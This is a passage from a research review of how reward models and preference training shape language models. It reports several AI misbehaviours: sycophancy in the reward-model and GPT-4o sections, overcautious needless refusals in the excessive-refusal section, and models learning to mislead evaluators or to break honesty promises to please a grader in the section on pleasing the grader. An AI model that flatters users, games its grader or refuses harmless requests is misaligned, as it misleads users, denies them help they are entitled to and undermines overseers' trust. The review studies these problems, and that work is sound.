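| Agreed with raters | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last two rows add up to the 26%. The second row also shows 26%, but this is a coincidence. The final column must leave out pairs that GPT-4 Turbo rated equally good, since these made up 73% of the data.

Many of the labels may have been at fault, though the term "resistance" implies that the reward model was. Where the reward model persistently disagreed with raters, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. The two models may both have been right where a rater was careless, or they may share a bias from similar pre-training text. Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand and often couldn't tell the answers apart. The 26% resistance rate is also close to the rate at which InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other, so ordinary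 disagreement between raters could account for it.

Their last experiment is clearer evidence that the reward model learned something other than the raters' criteria. They had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other answer rose by 13%.

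Reward models can also miss useful information in the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and all scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four numbers for each answer raised the best score to 0.84: its length, a toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and how close it was in meaning to the prompt. All four can be worked out from the text, so the models in effect already had this information and had failed to use it.

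### What reward models memorise

A reward model could get the 20 decisive pairs right without learning accuracy, by memorising them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how often this happens. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, the two datasets that record each rater's background, and trained 25 reward models on different random parts of each. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They defined memorisation as

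memorisation = P(rater's choice | pair in training) − P(rater's choice | pair not in training)

where P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the answer the rater preferred. If the models give that answer 95% after training on the pair and 40% otherwise, the difference is 55 points, and they are getting the pair right by remembering it. If the figures are 90% and 88%, a general rule covers the pair.

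Language models then labelled each answer for 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone. The researchers estimated how much these features, and facts about the raters and the data, explained each pair's result.

These models memorised most where raters had strongly preferred one answer. An ideal reward model would handle such obvious pairs by general rules and memorise only close ones. In PRISM, the training method may be partly responsible, since it took the strength of the rater's preference into account. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the researchers had to estimate that strength from other people's choices.

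Reward models can also learn traces of how a dataset was made. In PRISM, they learned to favour the writing style of the language models that usually won, and did badly on new pairs where a usually weak model had given the better answer. In Community Alignment, they memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Neither clue would help a reward model judge answers from outside the dataset.

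On pairs they had not trained on, the reward models favoured longer and more complex answers, and answers that did what the user asked. When raters had chosen a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word, the models tended to match that choice only if they had trained on the pair.

In the last pattern, a model fits the exceptions one by one but still applies its simple rule to everything else. A developer who checked it on its training data would see it handle the exceptions well. Compliance is a more defensible rule than length, though, because many guidelines define "helpful" mostly as doing what the user asked.

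The reward models had only about a billion parameters, but a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Each pair was missing from the training data of only five models, so the estimates for individual pairs are rough. The features are associated with memorisation, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't claim that they cause it.

### Features inside a reward model

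To find out what produces a score, researchers can look inside the network. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that makes this easier. They took the internal activity of a Llama 3 model halfway through its layers and trained a sparse autoencoder to describe it with tens of thousands of features, of which no more than about 0.3% can be active at once. They then discarded the later layers and computed the reward directly from the features:

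r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z is how strongly a feature is active at the end of the answer, and w is a weight learned from ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and described what they had in common. One feature, with a weight of +0.0008, responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

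Because the score is this sum, a feature's weight gives its exact contribution, which a regression from outside the model can only estimate. A developer can also change the weight. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted substantially on the targeted safety-related answers and very little on others.

The feature names are much less certain than the weights because GPT-4o inferred them from examples. A feature called "ethical considerations" might respond to moral reasoning or merely to words like "respectful". The calculation feature's examples are passages of technical work, and a positive weight means that technical-looking text raises the score whether or not the calculation is right. Researchers could test this by replacing a correct result with a wrong one and checking whether the feature's activity changes. SARM also has a special design, so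 its features don't show what an ordinary reward model has learned.

### Scores by criterion

Reward model benchmarks test some of the criteria separately. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores four answers to each prompt in five of the six domains, and exactly one is right, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had never been published. The table gives percentage scores for a dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the version built on Llama 3.1 8B), and for two general-purpose models acting as judges:

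| Domain | What the right answer does | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids false statements | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Math | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Precise instruction following | Obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Focus | Stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Safety | Declines a request that the model should not fulfil | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
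| Ties | Scores above every wrong answer | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Judging relevance takes two different skills, and Skywork is better at one than the other. It almost always recognises an off-topic answer but misses a broken instruction in a third of cases. No domain is devoted to coherence.

The safety score covers less than its name suggests, because each item has one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that favoured every refusal would do very well. RM-Bench guards against this by including 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right answer is to help. For the factuality score, two language models labelled answers as accurate or inaccurate. Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which both models agreed and spot-checked some, but an answer with an error that both models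 missed would still count as accurate.

These results are from 2025, and newer language models would probably be better judges. But the benchmark isn't saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a database entry covering 188 models.

A reward model can also improve on most criteria while getting worse on another. *VERA* (2026) adapted language model judges using Arena votes and another model's judgements, with no training aimed at safety. The best method improved five of the six RewardBench 2 scores, but accuracy on the sixth, safety, fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and from 81.1% to 57.3% for one with 14 billion. The votes may have contributed to this drop, since Arena's visitors overwhelmingly vote against refusals.

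### Wrong labels

Careless labelling mistakes mostly make a reward model's scores noisier, but mistakes with a common cause teach the model to favour that cause. Suppose that raters in the 100-pair example get ten labels wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, with eight among the 80 pairs and two among the 20, accuracy predicts 90 of the labels and length predicts 74, so training still favours accuracy. But if the raters made each mistake because a long false answer fooled them, all ten fall among the 20 pairs where accuracy and length favour different answers. Accuracy and length then predict 90 labels each, and it is no longer possible to tell from the data which one the raters were asked to judge.

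Public preference data contains many doubtful labels. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair four times. They kept a pair if GPT-4 made the same choice at least three times, even when it contradicted the rater. They removed pairs where its choices were evenly split, where the preferred answer was toxic, or where an answer was empty or identical to the other. On a cleaned test set, the accuracy of reward models in use at the time ranged from 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, to 80.2%. Such cleaning removes careless labels, but it also replaces the raters' judgement with GPT-4's, including any bias towards long or confident answers.

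Benchmarks have wrong labels too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for them in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Stronger models match a correct official answer more often than weaker ones do, so an official answer that they match less often is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 compared several strong models' verdicts on the 200 most suspicious items and classified 95% of the items as mislabelled. In one, the official best answer about business etiquette in Japan included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

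Some of the errors come from how benchmarks separate accuracy from style. RM-Bench's hard pairs match a brief answer with a detailed one that contains an inserted mistake. If the brief answer leaves out too much and the mistake is minor, the detailed answer may be better, but the benchmark still counts it as an error when a reward model scores that answer higher.

Wrong labels can also reveal that a reward model has learned the benchmark instead of the criteria. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has the highest average in the table above, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. It was trained on 40 million pairs from public datasets, which may overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned their data or chosen between versions with these benchmarks in mind. Land and Bikel can't tell from the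 model's judgments alone which of these happened, but either would make its benchmark scores a poor guide to how it judges new answers.

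## How do the raters' criteria change the trained model?

Training on raters' preferences improved InstructGPT on most of the criteria in its guidelines, though by very different amounts. The clearest gain was in following instructions. Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Some of that gain came from the earlier stage, when the model imitated answers written by raters. Training on the rankings improved it further. Ouyang and colleagues found that the fully trained model beat one trained only by imitation 73.4% of the time.

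InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The TruthfulQA results are less clear. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvement as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

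InstructGPT's improvement on toxicity depended on the prompt. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and about as many when it didn't. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. This fits the instruction for raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, since a model that learns to follow instructions will also follow requests for toxic text.

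Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement on two tests of social bias. One likely reason is that customers' prompts rarely led to outputs that denigrated a group, so very few rankings could have depended on that criterion.

Training also had side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced a list of possibilities and a statement that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

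### How a small tilt in the labels grows

Because several qualities are often correlated in the labels, a policy can also learn a trait that raters were never told to reward. A well-studied example is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes it more common.

They start from the usual objective, the reward minus the KL penalty for moving away from the base policy. If training found the best possible policy for that objective, the new probability of each answer would be

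π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(s × r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, s is the optimisation strength, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength s is 1/β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient, so a smaller penalty means stronger optimisation. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(sr) and divides by Z. A trait therefore becomes more common if the average of exp(sr) is higher among the base policy's answers that have the trait than among those that don't.

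In one of the paper's test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with this false belief and get a reward of 1, while the other 70% correct it and get 0.5.

| Optimisation strength | Weight of an agreeing answer | Weight of a correction | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1 | 1 | 30% |
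| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 54.6 | 96% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of half a point means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time and the correction 38% of the time. At strength 8, however, the policy almost never gives the correction.

The result also depends on how often the base policy endorses the belief before training. If only 1% of its answers had done so, the share at strength 4 would be 7%. Training has little to amplify when the base policy already assigns high probability to the correct answer, whatever the user thinks.

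Stronger optimisation can reduce sycophancy, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at strength 0.5 the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 34%. At strength 2, it falls to 7% because the excellent corrections get most of the weight.

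### From the raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also examined when raters' labels would give agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections. This depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each such pair, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that they prefer it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is above zero.

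A reward model can give a lower average score to the kind of answer that wins most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower than the corrections on average.

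Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, this preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### Does the measured tilt predict behaviour?

To measure how often reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The researchers scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The largest reward model, with about 7 billion parameters, did no better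 than the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

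The 30–40% figure is less reliable than the result about direction. The model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, so the answers that agreed with the user may also have been warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that. A few prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and real training only approximates both.

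### Do raters actually prefer agreement?

The best-known evidence that raters' criteria change the trained model comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were all sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they analysed it under that name, even though they could name the right one. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

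Developers had trained all five models on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the raters' labels. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to the raters' choices, as Movva and colleagues later did. On pairs held back from the fitting, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

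Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so even the strongest would raise a 50% chance to only about 56%. Under the formula for the trained policy, if 30% of the base policy's answers agreed with the user, a preference of that size would raise the share to 53% at strength 4.

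### Optimising against Anthropic's preference model

Sharma and colleagues next tested what happens when answers are selected to score well with the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The results were mixed:

- **Best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers per prompt.** Two kinds of sycophancy fell: changing an answer to suit the user, and repeating the user's mistakes. But the selected answers were still more sycophantic than those chosen by the same reward model after a user's request for truthful answers had been added to its input.
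- **Reinforcement learning, as Anthropic used it to train Claude 2.** Biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common as training went on. Sycophancy was already present at the start, so pre-training and imitation probably contributed too.

A last experiment used the reward model to score responses to 266 common misconceptions. Sycophantic answers, which endorsed the misconception, scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

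These figures come from a severe test, because the sycophantic answers were more persuasive than typical ones would be. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest, while people wrote the bare corrections.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the same sycophantic answers. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, probably because they couldn't always tell which answer was right. Loyalty to their own opinions can't explain the decline, since they had not written the prompts.

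### A re-check in 2026

Agreement is often the correct response, so counting how often raters prefer it doesn't distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. In validation tests, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of items.

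| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. Results differed between datasets when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's raters favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3.

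Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data supports the view that raters' preference for flattery depends on who is judging and what they are asked. They conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models learn to flatter. Even a small average gap in ratings can matter, because training can enlarge it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise the possibility that a reward model learns from well-deserved agreement that agreement in general scores well, but they trained no models on the human labels.

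When the researchers trained a small Llama model with AI feedback, the effect on sycophancy grew as training went on. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one AI judge rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than models trained to show the opposites. The difference was 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training.

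### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

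User ratings played a part at two points, the first of which was training. OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

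Changing the weights of the reward signals can make training increase sycophancy, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, while the user signal scores agreement 1 point above corrections. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal has the rest, corrections come out 0.2 points ahead and training reduces sycophancy. If the main signal has only 60%, agreement comes out 0.1 points ahead and training increases sycophancy.

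User ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

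People who press a thumbs-up button have no rating guidelines and are judging answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in this situation. OpenAI's update doesn't confirm their conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and offered its explanation only as an early assessment. It has not described an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the rest of the update.

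### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its number of answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

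Raters tend to trust confident answers, and reward models can learn to score them higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by attaching random confidence scores to answers. Given two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with high confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. Models trained with RLHF or DPO also rated their own confidence near the top of a 0-to-10 scale, while the versions from before that training used more of the scale.

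The effect on calibration was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. After ordinary PPO, Mistral 7B's calibration error rose, mostly by small amounts, on five of six tests when it answered without reasoning first. Llama 3 8B's error fell on four of the six. High confidence hurts calibration less if training has also made the model more accurate.

Researchers find larger increases when they compare raw models with finished assistants. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), post-training raised six open models' accuracy on a general knowledge test by an average of 3.7 points, and their calibration error by 13.1 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Post-training includes imitation as well as preference training, so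 these results can't be attributed to human ratings alone.

Training can make a model overconfident even when correctness, rather than raters' taste, decides which answer is preferred. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on pairs in which the correct answer always won. When checking its own work, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before training and about 45% afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks add to the problem, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

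Leng and colleagues corrected the bias in the reward itself. One of their methods changes the reward for an answer to

r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

where r̂ is the answer's score without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if the model was fully confident, while one that scores a point below average loses a point. On a test of common-sense questions, this reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 17.3 points after ordinary PPO to 4.6, with slightly higher accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training aimed directly at calibration cut the error from 38.3 points to 4.9, and accuracy rose slightly there too.

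Preference training can make a model hedge needlessly, as InstructGPT did, or make it overconfident, as later models were, depending on whether the labels and the reward model favour doubt or certainty.

### Excessive refusal

By the same arithmetic, training can make a model refuse too often. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a process on a server, and the base policy refuses 5% of the time because the question sounds violent. If the reward model makes the same mistake and scores a refusal one point higher than an answer, the policy will refuse 74% of the time at strength 4.

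Anthropic's early policies had a similar fault. They needlessly advised users to seek therapy. Preference data can also have the opposite effect on a reward model, as LMArena's votes against refusals did. So whether a model refuses too often or too rarely depends partly on which prompts the raters saw and whether they ever preferred a refusal when one was necessary.

### Learning to please the grader

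*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training can raise evaluators' approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct.

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. The models then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing,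 and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader in these experiments was an automated process, so the result doesn't show that models treat human raters the same way.

### What has reduced sycophancy?

Some recent models rarely agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each message pressed the model to accept a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The low rates show that current training doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy. But the developers used different data, reward models and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the low rates.

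The effect of personal information is easier to isolate because the researchers changed nothing else. A one-paragraph profile of the user, just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the combined increase was only 2.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should leave profiles out, or summarise them differently, when a user needs correcting.

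The user's manner has an even larger effect. Across the 14 models, the average rate was 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when they did not. Testing with messages from polite, curious users would therefore miss much of the problem.

During training, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example about muscle and fat, it is 0.5 points, equal to the advantage that agreement had, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To apply the penalty, the developer needs software that can recognise both a false belief and a subtle endorsement of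 it, and the policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

To fix the problems with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mostly changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, committed to treating personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, and promised to give its testers' impressions more weight even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up given seconds after reading an answer can't measure.

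## Do separate scores, rules or rubrics work better than one overall ranking?

Explicit criteria tend to work better than an overall ranking when someone can write down in advance what a good answer must contain, for example when a user gives detailed instructions or a medical question has a known answer. In ordinary conversation, a reward model trained on overall preferences often does as well or better. Some of the best results come from combining explicit criteria with overall preferences.

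An overall ranking doesn't show the rater's reasons, so developers have tried giving each criterion its own score, training on written rules, and writing a rubric for each prompt. Coyne also recommends judging each quality separately.

### A score for each criterion

In the simplest version, raters score every answer on several scales, a reward model learns to predict each score, and the developer combines the predictions:

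reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the predicted score on one criterion, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. A developer who finds the trained model too wordy can give verbosity a negative weight without collecting new labels.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers an unusually fair comparison of separate scores with overall preferences, because the same raters scored both answers to a prompt and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with one better and one worse answer.

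| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Choices between answers | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Training on five separate scores worked no better than training on one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. They used the strength of each preference by multiplying each pair's loss by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. This weighting accounts for the rise from 91.5 to 92.7.

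Combining scores and choices worked best, probably because they capture different things. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The performance gaps between the methods are small, though, and come from a single benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to write out the raters' reasons before choosing an answer. It scored 88.1, while a similar model that only chose an answer scored 90.0. Writing out the reasons therefore made the judgements slightly worse, at least with a small training set of explanations in the raters' own words.

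Separate scores do have a practical advantage because each one is meaningful by itself. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard every answer below 3. With Bradley-Terry scores, which ran from −33.5 to 2.7 for the best model on the same benchmark, a developer can only compare answers to the same prompt.

An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), found a larger benefit, but its rewards also identified where each fault was. The researchers asked workers to mark the irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of an answer, the sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and any missing information. They then trained a separate reward model on each kind of fault. In one example, a model's answer contains a false sentence, that water takes longer to boil at high altitude,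 followed by a true one, that it boils at a lower temperature there. A single preference reward marks down the whole answer, while the factuality reward subtracts half a point after the first sentence and adds half a point after the second.

The model trained this way beat one trained on overall preferences on all three kinds of fault. Workers also agreed more about each kind of fault than about which answer was better, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. But the study both separated the kinds of fault and scored where they occurred, so the gain can't be credited to separate criteria alone. In a test with toxicity as the only criterion, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut the average worst-case toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081, which suggests that location accounts for part of the gain. The models were also very small by current standards.

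Another weakness of fixed weights is that a criterion's importance depends on the task. Brevity, for example, matters more in a text message than in a legal brief. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that sets the weights of ten named criteria according to the prompt. Of the methods tested for choosing which criterion labels to collect, the best one helped the model learn to recognise the criteria faster, but did not make its predictions of overall preferences more accurate.

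### Training on written rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind trained separate reward models on raters' choices between replies from its chatbot Sparrow and on their judgements of whether replies broke rules. People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, less often than they did with the comparison models.

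Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with a language model's. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose between answers, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic wanted principles that people could inspect and that it could change without collecting new human labels.

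Like human labels, these labels still leave out the reasons for each choice. OpenAI avoided this by putting the rules into the reward itself. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives example instructions for scoring answers to a request that the model should refuse. A short apology that says the model can't help earns 7. Each fault, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and an answer with forbidden content gets 1. OpenAI turned rules like these into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, and a language model checks each one. A small function, fitted to match the rankings the rules imply, converts the results into a safety score. OpenAI adds this to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

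Training with these rewards reached 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. This method suits refusals well because the company decides what a good refusal looks like and can write the whole standard down.

### A rubric for one prompt

A rubric goes further and lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Take the user who wants to hide tablets in the food of a father with dementia. A developer might write three items:

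| Item | Weight | Full answer | Cautious answer | Referral | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to ask a pharmacist before crushing the tablets | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests foods that would hide the taste | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Says to involve a doctor in the decision to give medicine secretly | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.3** | **0.8** | **0.7** | **0** |

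The referral is a new answer that sends the user to a pharmacist and a doctor but gives no practical help. The reward is the weight of the items an answer satisfies, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. During training, a language model usually makes these checks.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write such rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, another 5 for using the right formula, and 4 for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.

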